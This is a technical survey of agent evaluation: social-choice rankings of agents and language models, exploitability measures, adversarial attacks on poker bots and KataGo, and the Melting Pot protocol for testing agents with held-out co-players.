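Gemp and colleagues use a vote to find the best action when there are no payoffs to average. Lanctot and colleagues apply the same idea directly to agents in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, and call their method Voting-as-Evaluation. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the rankings. When agents play each other, each match is a vote that ranks only the agents who took part. The method compares scores only within a task, so evaluators don't have to convert between units such as seconds in a race and goals in a match.

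### A five-event pentathlon

Their main example has three agents competing in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. The results are:

| First | Second | Third | Number of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 2 |
| B | C | A | 1 |
| A | C | B | 1 |
| A | B | C | 1 |

The preference matrix N counts the events in which the row agent finishes ahead of the column agent. The margin matrix M is that count minus the number of events in which the row agent finishes behind.

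| | N: A | N: B | N: C | M: A | M: B | M: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. A and C tie at 6 points, and B has 3. Copeland's rule gives an agent one point for each rival it beats head to head and half a point for each tie. C wins with 2 points, ahead of A with 1 and B with 0. The results differ because A's wide margin over B raises its Borda score but counts as only one win under Copeland's rule.

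An agent that beats every rival head to head, as C does, is called a Condorcet winner. A scoring rule, which awards fixed points for each position, can't put C ahead of A, because both have two first places, two seconds and one third. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) uses the same pattern of votes to show that no scoring rule can always pick the Condorcet winner. Elo can't separate A and C either, since each wins six of its ten comparisons.

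### What each rule guarantees

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It is population-consistent if an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set.

In voting theory, agents are clones if they are next to each other in every ranking, with no other agent between them, even if their results differ. A voting rule is clone-consistent if adding a clone never changes whether a given agent outside the group wins, or whether some member of the group wins.

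Lanctot and colleagues list the properties of the main rules:

| Rule | How it works | Condorcet | Population | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | No | Yes | No |
| Approval | Counts finishes in the top k | No | Yes | No |
| Borda | Adds up points for each position | No | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Counts rivals beaten head to head | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny-Young | Finds the ranking that contradicts the votes least | Yes | No | No |
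| Ranked pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin down, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schulze | Compares chains of head-to-head wins by their weakest link | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | Gives each agent a probability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No deterministic rule can be both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent. Brandt and colleagues present a short proof that needs only nine votes. Suppose six tasks produce the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, twice each. The agents form a cycle, and the rule has to select at least one of them, say A. (If it selects B or C, the same argument works with the letters changed.) Three more tasks produce the rankings A-C-B, A-C-B and C-A-B. The head-to-head results are:

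| Tasks | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six | 4–2 | 4–2 | 4–2 |
| Last three | 3–0 | 0–3 | 1–2 |
| All nine | 7–2 | 4–5 | 5–4 |

A is the Condorcet winner on the last three tasks, so it wins on both sets. Population consistency therefore requires it to win on all nine tasks. But C beats both rivals across the nine, so Condorcet consistency requires C to be the only winner. With three agents, nine is the smallest number of votes that makes this conflict unavoidable. A developer whose agent loses under a Condorcet rule might truthfully report that it came first, or joint first, on each part of the benchmark.

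*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kemeny-Young as the only neutral rule that is both Condorcet-consistent and "consistent". This does not contradict the table, because "consistent" here refers to complete rankings. If two sets of tasks give the same full ranking, the combined set must give it too, but if they agree only on the winner, the combined set need not have the same winner.

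### Maximal lotteries

One way around the conflict is to let the rule return probabilities. Imagine two evaluators who each name an agent, with the margin between the two agents as the payoff. This margin game is zero-sum, and M is its payoff table. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy for it, meaning a set of probabilities p for which

Σₓ pₓ M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every agent y

so no agent beats the lottery on average. In the pentathlon, C gets a probability of 1.

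Now suppose B and C swap places in the event where A came first and C second. B then beats C by 3 to 2, which completes a cycle in which A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery gives C 60% and the other two 20% each. Against B, for example, the lottery's average margin is 0.2 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. Borda, by contrast, now puts A alone in first place, with 6 points to C's 5.

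In the nine-task example, the first six tasks give each agent a probability of one third, and the last three give A a probability of 1. Because these two lotteries differ, population consistency does not constrain the result for the combined set, and C can win it without violating the property. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves that, under a few basic conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and a stronger form of clone consistency, which also determines how clones share their probability. It also proves that no deterministic rule can combine population consistency with even ordinary clone consistency.

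Maximal lotteries resemble Nash averaging, but the payoffs count tasks won instead of measuring how large the wins were. Nash averaging ranks agents by their average result against the equilibrium, while maximal lotteries rank them by their probability in the equilibrium, so all agents outside it would tie at zero.

To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues sort the agents into levels as in Nash clustering, but use a maximal lottery in each round. An agent's score is the number of levels below its own plus its probability in that level's lottery. In the original pentathlon, C scores 3, A scores 2 and B scores 1. A whole-number score means the agent beats every other agent left in that round, and a level with several agents indicates a cycle or a tie.

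### Atari programs and language models

Lanctot and colleagues first applied nine voting rules to eight Atari programs, using each program's average score on each of 54 games. No two games produced the same ranking, but all nine rules put Rainbow first. Only A3C, which uses a different type of learning algorithm from the rest, changed position relative to the others. It came second under plurality because it had the best score on 12 games, but most rules put it fourth or fifth.

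The choice of voting rule mattered more once the researchers added human players and a random program. Human players had the best score on 19 games and Rainbow on 11, so human players ranked first under plurality. They ranked sixth under Borda and seventh under Copeland because they did poorly on many other games. Rainbow still beat every other competitor head to head. The order of the original eight programs hardly changed, whereas Nash averaging had switched to a largely different set of games.

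A3C and a program called Dueling DDQN tied head to head and both beat everyone below them, so any split of the probability between them is an equilibrium. The difference between their fractional scores from the repeated lotteries, 3.98 for A3C and 3.02 for Dueling DDQN, is therefore not evidence that A3C is better. After the researchers added the two new competitors, Dueling DDQN scored 5.83 and A3C 5.17. Brandl and Brandt note that the maximal lottery is always unique when the number of voters is odd, but here the voters were the 54 games, an even number.

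GPT-4 came first under every voting rule on AgentBench's eight tasks. The repeated lotteries sorted the 25 models into 17 levels, and each of the top six models had a level to itself. The benchmark's overall scores for text-davinci-002 and text-bison-001 differed by only 0.07 points, but text-davinci-002 beat every model ranked below it in head-to-head comparisons.

The researchers found a true cycle in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The data covered 33,000 conversations with 20 models. Among the weaker models, GPT4All beat RWKV by two votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by two. The lottery gave GPT4All 83% and the others about 8% each, while other Condorcet rules ranked the three in order. Two of the three margins were only two votes, so this cycle could easily be noise.

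### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Kemeny-Young selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise comparisons in the votes. This count of contradictions is the Kendall-tau distance, summed over all votes. For the pentathlon, the selected ranking is C-A-B, which contradicts five of the fifteen comparisons. Every other order contradicts more. Finding the best ranking is difficult because the number of possible rankings grows extremely fast with the number of agents, reaching about 21 trillion for 16 agents.

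Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace the count with a smooth function that a computer can minimise in small steps. Each agent a gets a rating θₐ within a fixed range, and the loss is

L(θ) = Σₐ,ᵦ N(a, b) σ((θᵦ − θₐ)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different agents, and τ sets how sharp the function is. Each vote for a over b adds nearly 1 to the loss if a's rating is far below b's, and nearly 0 if it is far above. With τ = 1 and equal ratings for all three pentathlon agents, the loss is 7.5. Ratings of 2 for C, 1 for A and 0 for B reduce it to 6.2, and ratings of 30, 20 and 10 reduce it to almost exactly 5, the number of contradictions.

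Elo can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, as it did with the three players it misranked. Suppose two tasks rank the agents A-B-C and three rank them C-A-B. C beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but Elo puts A first because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six. Under the new loss, raising a Condorcet winner's rating always reduces the total loss, because the winner has more votes for it than against it in every pairing. The winner therefore has the highest allowed rating whenever the loss is minimized.

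Gradient descent, the usual way to minimise such a function, may stop before finding the minimum. The researchers tested it on thousands of sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. Among cases with a Condorcet winner, it ranked that winner first at least 92% of the time in each group of problems with up to 500 candidates, but 56% of the time with more than 500. They also offer a variant, based on a Fenchel-Young loss, that reliably reaches its minimum. This variant does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner will rank first and, like Elo, it puts A first in the five-task example.

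*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses Soft Condorcet Optimization to combine results from different games. It ranks 16 candidate algorithms in each game by their α-Rank scores, then merges these rankings into one.

### Predicting Diplomacy games

Diplomacy is a seven-player game in which players negotiate, form and betray alliances, and compete for territory. Lanctot and colleagues used 31,049 games that 52,958 people played online between 2008 and 2019. A payoff table covering every possible line-up of these players would need about 10³³ entries, but voting needs only the order in which the seven players finished each game.

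Each of 50 random splits of the data had 28,049 games for ranking the players and 3,000 for testing the ranking. The error is the number of pairs of players, out of 21 in each game, that finished in the opposite order to the ranking. Copeland had the lowest error, and both it and approval voting were significantly better than Elo. Plurality was about as good as Elo, and Borda was worse.

The advantage over Elo disappeared in the later study. Lanctot and colleagues changed the splits so that every player in the test games also appeared in the games used for ranking.

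| Method | Average number of wrong pairs out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 8.57 |
| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 8.10 |
| Fenchel-Young variant | 8.05 |

A random order would get 10.5 pairs wrong on average, so all of these methods predict only modestly well. Elo gets about 60% of pairs right, and the best method gets just under 62%. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the two lowest error figures were taken at the point in training where error on the test games was lowest, before it rose again. The best predictor was also the variant without the Condorcet guarantee, so the result doesn't show that Condorcet consistency improves predictions. The researchers couldn't run maximal lotteries or ranked pairs with so many players. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) call Elo a consistently reliable choice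 in practice, despite its known failures.

### Margins of victory and irrelevant rivals

Votes don't record the size of a win, so an agent that leads a rival by one point on 28 Atari games and trails it badly on the other 26 still wins head to head. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded scores may contain useful information.

Voting also counts small score differences in full, even if they are due to chance. In another experiment, Lanctot and colleagues compared seven prompts for summarising text on five tasks, and the scores were close. A prompt asking for simple words was the Condorcet winner, but Borda and plurality each chose a different prompt. Nash averaging, which gave weight to only two of the tasks, ranked the Condorcet winner last. With so few tasks and such similar scores, the data may not be enough to show which prompt is best.

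Ignoring margins can make a benchmark easier or harder to manipulate, depending on the voting rule. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to top a leaderboard, assuming the model then comes first on those tasks. For 4,507 models and the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language problems, the median was 13 tasks under a plain average. It was 22 under mean win rate, which gives the same order as Borda if there are no ties, and only 12 under head-to-head majorities. A model that comes first on half of the tasks can't lose to any rival by majority, however badly it does on the rest. Under Borda, it loses thousands of points on any task where it places low among thousands of models.

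Rankings can also depend on agents that have no chance of winning. With two votes for A-B-C and three for C-A-B, Borda gives A 7 points and C 6. If B withdraws, C beats A by 3 to 2. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) connects this problem to Arrow's theorem, a result on the limits of combining rankings. Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more sensitive the result was to trivial changes, so using scores doesn't remove the problem.

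### Copies of tasks

Clone consistency protects a ranking against copies of agents, but not against copies of tasks. In the earlier example, X has the best score on tasks 1 and 2 and Z has the best score on task 3, so X is the Condorcet winner. Adding one variant of task 3 makes every pair tie at 2–2, and adding a second makes Z the Condorcet winner. Under any Condorcet-consistent rule, if copies of one task make up more than half of the votes, the agent that is best on that task wins.

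Lanctot and colleagues want evaluators to be able to weight tasks by repeating them. They demonstrated this with 37 language models from HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark, treating measures such as accuracy, efficiency and toxicity as the voters. With equal weights, text-davinci-002 came first under Borda and all of the Condorcet rules. The researchers then imagined a user who cares most about avoiding harm, and counted toxicity five times and bias and fairness three times each. There was no longer a Condorcet winner, and seven of the nine rules put YaLM first.

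If evaluators publish such weights, readers who disagree can try others. But accidental copies of a task count as much as deliberate ones, so evaluators would have to look for overlapping tasks before setting the weights.

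## The worst case: how much a dedicated opponent can win

Every rating described so far depends on somebody's choice of opponents, tasks or voters. Exploitability instead measures how much an agent loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives the usual reason for measuring this. Tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' flaws but are easy to exploit themselves.

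### Exploitability and NashConv

In a two-player zero-sum game, let v be the value of the game for the agent's seat, which is the average payoff that equilibrium play guarantees there. The exploitability of a strategy π is

v − min u(π, π′)

where the minimum is over every strategy π′ that the opponent could use.

Take a rock-paper-scissors player that chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a field with equal numbers of rocks, papers and scissors it breaks even, just as the uniform mixture does. Against this player:

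- rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 per game,
- paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25,
- scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

The opponent that does best against this player always chooses paper, and the player loses an average of 0.25 per game to it. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is also 0.25 per game. The player's average score against the even field does not show this.

Subtracting v matters when one seat has an advantage. In 3×3 Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of the board without seeing each other's stones, and the first player can always win. A second player that loses every game has an exploitability of zero, because no strategy can do better against perfect play.

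NashConv applies the same idea to a whole line-up. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

If both players use the rock-heavy mixture, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5. NashConv is zero exactly when the line-up is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel out, so NashConv is the sum of what the two best responses earn. Calculating it doesn't require knowing v.

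Papers follow different conventions for reporting exploitability, so two papers can publish different numbers for the same pair of strategies. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides NashConv by the number of players, which gives 0.25 here. With two players, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the larger of their exploitabilities.

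### Exact computation

Finding a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium because only one side's strategy has to be computed. Once an evaluator freezes the agent, its moves can be treated as chance events with known probabilities. The computation works backwards from the ends of the game, choosing the action with the highest average payoff wherever the opponent has a choice.

Hidden information complicates this, since the opponent must act the same way in all situations it can't tell apart. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip, gets one of three cards (jack, queen or king) and may bet one more chip. Suppose the agent always bets with a king and bets half the time with a jack. An opponent who holds the queen and faces a bet can infer that the agent has the king with probability 2/3. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, which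 is an average loss of 0.67 chips. The best response is therefore to call, which shows that the agent is bluffing too often.

The computation also has to use the real game. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains agents inside a learned model of a game but evaluates them by going through every decision in the real game, with the exact probabilities of all chance events. Errors in the learned model therefore can't hide an agent's weaknesses.

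For years, researchers mostly reported exact worst-case values for very small games such as Leduc poker. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released software that computes these values in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games with roughly 6 to 27 million distinct decision situations each. They used it to compare seven training algorithms over 7,000 runs. General-purpose methods, which gradually shift the policy towards actions that earn more, matched or beat more elaborate algorithms designed to approach equilibrium.

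Many researchers had dismissed the simpler methods, partly because of matches against opponents that differed from paper to paper. Rudolph and colleagues instead tested all seven algorithms the same way, by measuring their exploitability. Head-to-head matches among the trained agents produced similar results, which supports their view that in complex games, agents with low exploitability also tend to win in practice. They caution that four of their five games are rather alike and that other settings might have helped the losing algorithms.

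Calculating how much a dedicated opponent can win is barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. It is out of reach for larger games such as the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

### Training an opponent

Timbers and colleagues replace the exact best response with a learned one. They freeze the agent and train an opponent against it, using reinforcement learning and a search that looks ahead using the agent's own policy. The opponent's winnings approximate the agent's exploitability.

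In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where the maximum an opponent can win is known exactly, the trained opponents won between 86% and nearly 100% of it. One of the agents tested had learned Leduc poker by a standard reinforcement learning method. It lost 0.72 chips a hand to a near-equilibrium program but would have lost 2.39 to a perfect exploiter. An agent that acted at random would have lost slightly less to a perfect exploiter. Most of the trained agent's weakness didn't show in the match against the near-equilibrium program, because an equilibrium player doesn't adjust its play to exploit mistakes.

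No opponent can win more than the best response does, so any opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness at least that large, but a failed attack proves very little. In chess, the method of Timbers and colleagues learned to beat a program from an early stage of training but not from later stages. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The program was still far from unbeatable, since without search it couldn't beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine.

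Training an opponent is also slow. For Leduc poker, it takes 150 seconds, while the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, so training makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible.

In chess and Go, exploitability itself is a crude measure. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

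### Poker programs and the option of folding

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a cheaper way to attack poker programs. Their method, local best response, needs no training. It does need the program's action probabilities for every hand it might hold. At each decision it takes three steps:

1. It updates the probability of each of the opponent's 1,326 possible hands, based on how often the program would have acted as it did with that hand.
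2. For each bet it is considering, it works out how likely the program is to fold, and its own chance of winning if the program stays in.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected profit, assuming that nobody bets again.

The assumption in the last step is usually false, but the method still plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the most a dedicated opponent can win.

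The four programs tested came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and included the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. Losses are measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, because it loses the big blind (1,000) half the time and the small blind (500) the other half.

| Program | Loss when the attacker bets from the first round | Largest loss found |
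|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The top three entries in the 2016 competition were closely matched, with fewer than 24 units separating them in their matches with each other, but at least two of them shared a very large weakness.

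Always folding is still a worse strategy in general, because it loses 750 to everybody, whereas these programs beat most opponents and lose thousands only to an attacker who knows their strategies in detail.

The two columns differ only in how the attacker plays. In the first, the attacker considers 56 bet sizes from the start and often bets too early. The second shows the attacker's best result against each program, which always came from waiting until the third round to bet. Someone who had tried only the first attack would have concluded that both versions of Hyperborean might be safer than folding.

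Lisý and Bowling attribute much of the weakness to the programs treating groups of similar hands as identical to simplify the game. Even an attacker that could only call or fold won between 407 and 1,048 units per hand. They also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had learned only a few bet sizes. When local best response used the same few sizes, it lost 536 units per hand, although a true best response would have won 90. When it used other sizes, local best response won 2,403 units per hand.

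Different attacks also miss different weaknesses. In a simplified no-limit game, Timbers and colleagues tested their trained opponent and local best response against strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player that acts at random, the trained opponent won 99% of the possible winnings and local best response won 65%. Against a player that always calls, the trained opponent won 69% and local best response won 99%.

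### Beating superhuman Go programs

In the best-known case, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponents could see how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but not the network's weights.

The researchers' first adversary found a simple trick that worked when KataGo didn't search ahead. They blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. At that level, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

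The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges, often until just before the decisive loss. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This cycle is consistent with Czarnecki and colleagues' expectation of few cycles among the strongest players, because two of its members are weak. But it shows that a program near the top in overall strength can still lose to one far below it.

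KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against an updated version that searched 32 positions per move. After further training, though, the adversary won 47% of its games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was a later version of KataGo with more of this special training. The second was a program trained over nine rounds, in each of which an attacker learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the attacker. The third used a vision transformer in case the usual type of neural network caused the weakness. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence, and the table shows the adversaries' results when the defenders searched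 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the successful adversaries used variants of the same basic attack. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but the programs seem to have learned to recognise particular variants instead of the general idea.

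The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. Another adversary, with less than 5% of the nine-round program's computation, won 81% of its games when that program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that training against enough attacks might eventually work, but this would require ways to find attacks with much less computation.

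*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations that an agent handles badly. This takes less computation than training an opponent, but the result is weaker because an opponent may not be able to bring about those situations from a normal start.

### Exploiting the weak and resisting the strong

To profit from the rock-heavy player, an agent has to give up the safety of the uniform mixture and play more paper. Always playing paper earns 0.25 per game against that player but loses 1 per game to an opponent who always plays scissors. Playing paper a quarter of the time and the uniform mixture otherwise cuts both figures to a quarter. In both cases, the possible loss is four times the expected profit. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can become highly exploitable if the agent has misjudged its opponent.

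Equilibrium play can protect a language model against strong opponents, but it can also stop the model from beating weak ones. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests that measure how well language models understand other minds, reports on common open models that faced an opponent playing rock 100 times in a row. The models soon predicted the next rock correctly but kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This matched equilibrium play but did not take advantage of the opponent's predictability. Against ten strong pattern-matching programs in *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a prompting method that helps a model to randomise kept its average score near zero.

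The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues measures both abilities. An agent's population return is its average score per match against the 43 competition programs. Its within-population exploitability is its average loss to the program that beats it by the most. The aggregate score is the population return minus the within-population exploitability.

| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate |
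|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Best regret-minimising agent | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Phasenbott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |

Phasenbott, a competition program like Greenberg, earns more on average than the language model but ranks below it because one opponent beats it badly. The uniform mixture's loss of 9.3 is noise, since its true exploitability is zero.

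The conflict is clearest among the regret-minimising agents, which adjust their play to avoid choices that look bad in hindsight. Lanctot and colleagues gave one such agent a memory of zero, one or two previous rounds. Its average return rose from 63 to 168 and then 174, while its worst loss rose from 22 to 48 and then 100. The second round of memory added about 6 points to the average return but more than 50 to the worst loss.

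*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote game-playing programs, each of which had to beat an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. Improving the programs with an intensive evolutionary search produced an average of 51 points and a worst loss of 25, while a simpler revision process produced an average of 160 and a worst loss of 38. The paper's explanation is that the equilibrium gives less and less weight to weak opponents, so a thorough search stops looking for ways to beat them. The worst-loss figures varied a lot between runs, so the difference in average return is the firmer result.

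But the two aims don't always conflict. Greenberg has both the highest average and a very small worst loss. It extends an earlier competition winner that tracks which of many methods, including random guessing, has been working. An agent like this can exploit predictable opponents and play randomly when its predictions fail.

PopRL, the best learning agent, had an advantage over the others because it trained partly against the 43 programs. Another agent averaged about 220 after training on all of them, but only 120 to 130 against ten programs kept out of its training.

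The worst loss is also only a lower bound on what a dedicated opponent could win. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each of the 43 programs, and the most successful attacker won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the most damaging opponent within the population. Greenberg's loss of 3.7 therefore doesn't show that it is nearly unexploitable, and an opponent that had studied its code might win much more.

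A small test population can make this bound almost useless. Hennes and colleagues also tested their programs in repeated Leduc poker against three opponents: one near equilibrium, one that always calls and one that folds whenever it can. Their best method's worst loss was 4.4, which they describe as competitive with equilibrium play. That loss came against the near-equilibrium opponent, which doesn't adapt to mistakes, and none of the three opponents tried to exploit the programs.

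### More than two players and shared interests

NashConv can be calculated for any number of players, and *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average gain per player as its measure. With more than two players, a value of zero still means that the strategies form an equilibrium, but it no longer means that a player's strategy is safe against opponents who change theirs.

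Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them 1 point. If all three choose at random, everyone averages zero points and nobody can gain by changing alone, so NashConv is zero. Now suppose two of them agree to always choose heads. The third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point per game. NashConv doesn't measure this risk because it counts only what each player could gain by changing alone.

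In mixed-motive games, a low NashConv can also go with a bad result for everyone. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, NashConv is 0 for mutual defection but 4 for mutual cooperation, where each player could gain 2 points by defecting. Wellman and colleagues use the term regret for the largest gain available to any single player, which is also lower for mutual defection. Like α-Rank, NashConv and regret measure how stable a line-up is rather than how well its members do.

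The worst opponent can also mean either one that maximises its own payoff or one that minimises the agent's. These are the same in a zero-sum game but different when the players share interests. In Bach or Stravinsky, the first player can guarantee an average of 1.2 against even a hostile partner by choosing Bach 40% of the time. With a partner who always chooses Bach, that mixture still averages 1.2, while always choosing Bach earns 3.

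In a common-interest game, the worst partner may be one that refuses to do anything useful. Every agent could then get the same terrible score, making the test useless for comparing them. Lauffer, Shah and Carroll (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, propose requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its behaviour would be the best choice with at least one possible partner. This excludes pure sabotage but still allows a partner who always chooses Stravinsky, since that is the best choice with someone else who does the same.

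### Will the agent ever meet its worst opponent?

Most opponents can't freeze an agent, query it at will and practise against it for thousands of computing days. An agent that plays ordinary people may do better by exploiting common mistakes than by protecting itself against an attacker it never meets. Exploitability doesn't account for how likely each opponent is, so it isn't enough to decide how much average performance is worth giving up for safety.

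One compromise is to measure how difficult an agent is to exploit. Tseng and colleagues propose three tests: whether an opponent can make the agent commit losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary, and whether giving the agent more time to compute each move overcomes the weakness. These tests are more informative for Go than exploitability, which would probably be close to its maximum for every existing program.

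The effort needed to find an exploit can still be a misleading guide to the risk, because copying one may take almost no effort. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Other people have since used the attack against several other top Go programs.

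## Success with unfamiliar co-players in mixed-motive games

Unlike a dedicated opponent, most unfamiliar co-players aren't trying to make an agent fail, but they weren't trained to suit it either. In a mixed-motive game, the agent has to work out which of them to join, copy, avoid or resist. Its training return doesn't show whether it can do this, because that return comes from playing with familiar partners.

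Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, present a test suite that scores agents with co-players they did not meet in training. The method comes from supervised learning, where researchers score an image classifier on images it has never seen, because a classifier that had only memorised its training images would get those right. They give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be the majority on the road or a small minority among human drivers and rival brands, so the cars have to cope with both.

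### Where the analogy with a test set fails

Evaluators have to write or train the held-out co-players because there is no existing collection to draw them from. The test score therefore estimates an agent's success only with the kinds of players the evaluators thought of. In image classification, by contrast, test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so the score estimates how well the classifier will do on more images of that kind.

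Co-players also react to the agent being tested, whereas an image stays the same whatever the classifier answers. A player that cooperates until someone betrays it may keep cooperating with one agent and become hostile to another, so two agents in the same test can face quite different problems. There is no correct label either, because the best answer is whatever earns the most reward, which in a mixed-motive game may be cheating a partner.

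The main reason for held-out testing still holds. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) argues that researchers who don't measure generalization may mistake agents' growing adaptation to each other for progress. A bad score with reasonable but unfamiliar co-players is good evidence of this problem, while a good score is weaker evidence of general skill because the agent might still fail with other unfamiliar co-players.

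### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot uses the term "substrate" for a game without its players, including the map, the objects and the rules. In the substrate Clean Up, for example, seven players earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a nearby river. Players see only the part of the map around them and have to discover the rules by playing.

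The agents under test form the focal population, and the held-out co-players form the background population. A scenario combines a substrate, a background population and a division of the seats between the two groups. The test then works as follows:

1. The developer trains a focal population on the substrate by any method, with unlimited practice but without access to the background players.
2. For each scenario, the evaluator fills the focal seats with random draws from the focal population and the other seats with background players.
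3. They play, usually for 1,000 steps per episode. The agents can react to what they have seen during the episode, but their policies no longer change.
4. The evaluator averages the returns of the focal players only.

With cᵢ = 1 for a focal seat, cᵢ = 0 for a background seat and m focal seats in total, the score is

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

where E[Rᵢ] is the expected return of the player in seat i.

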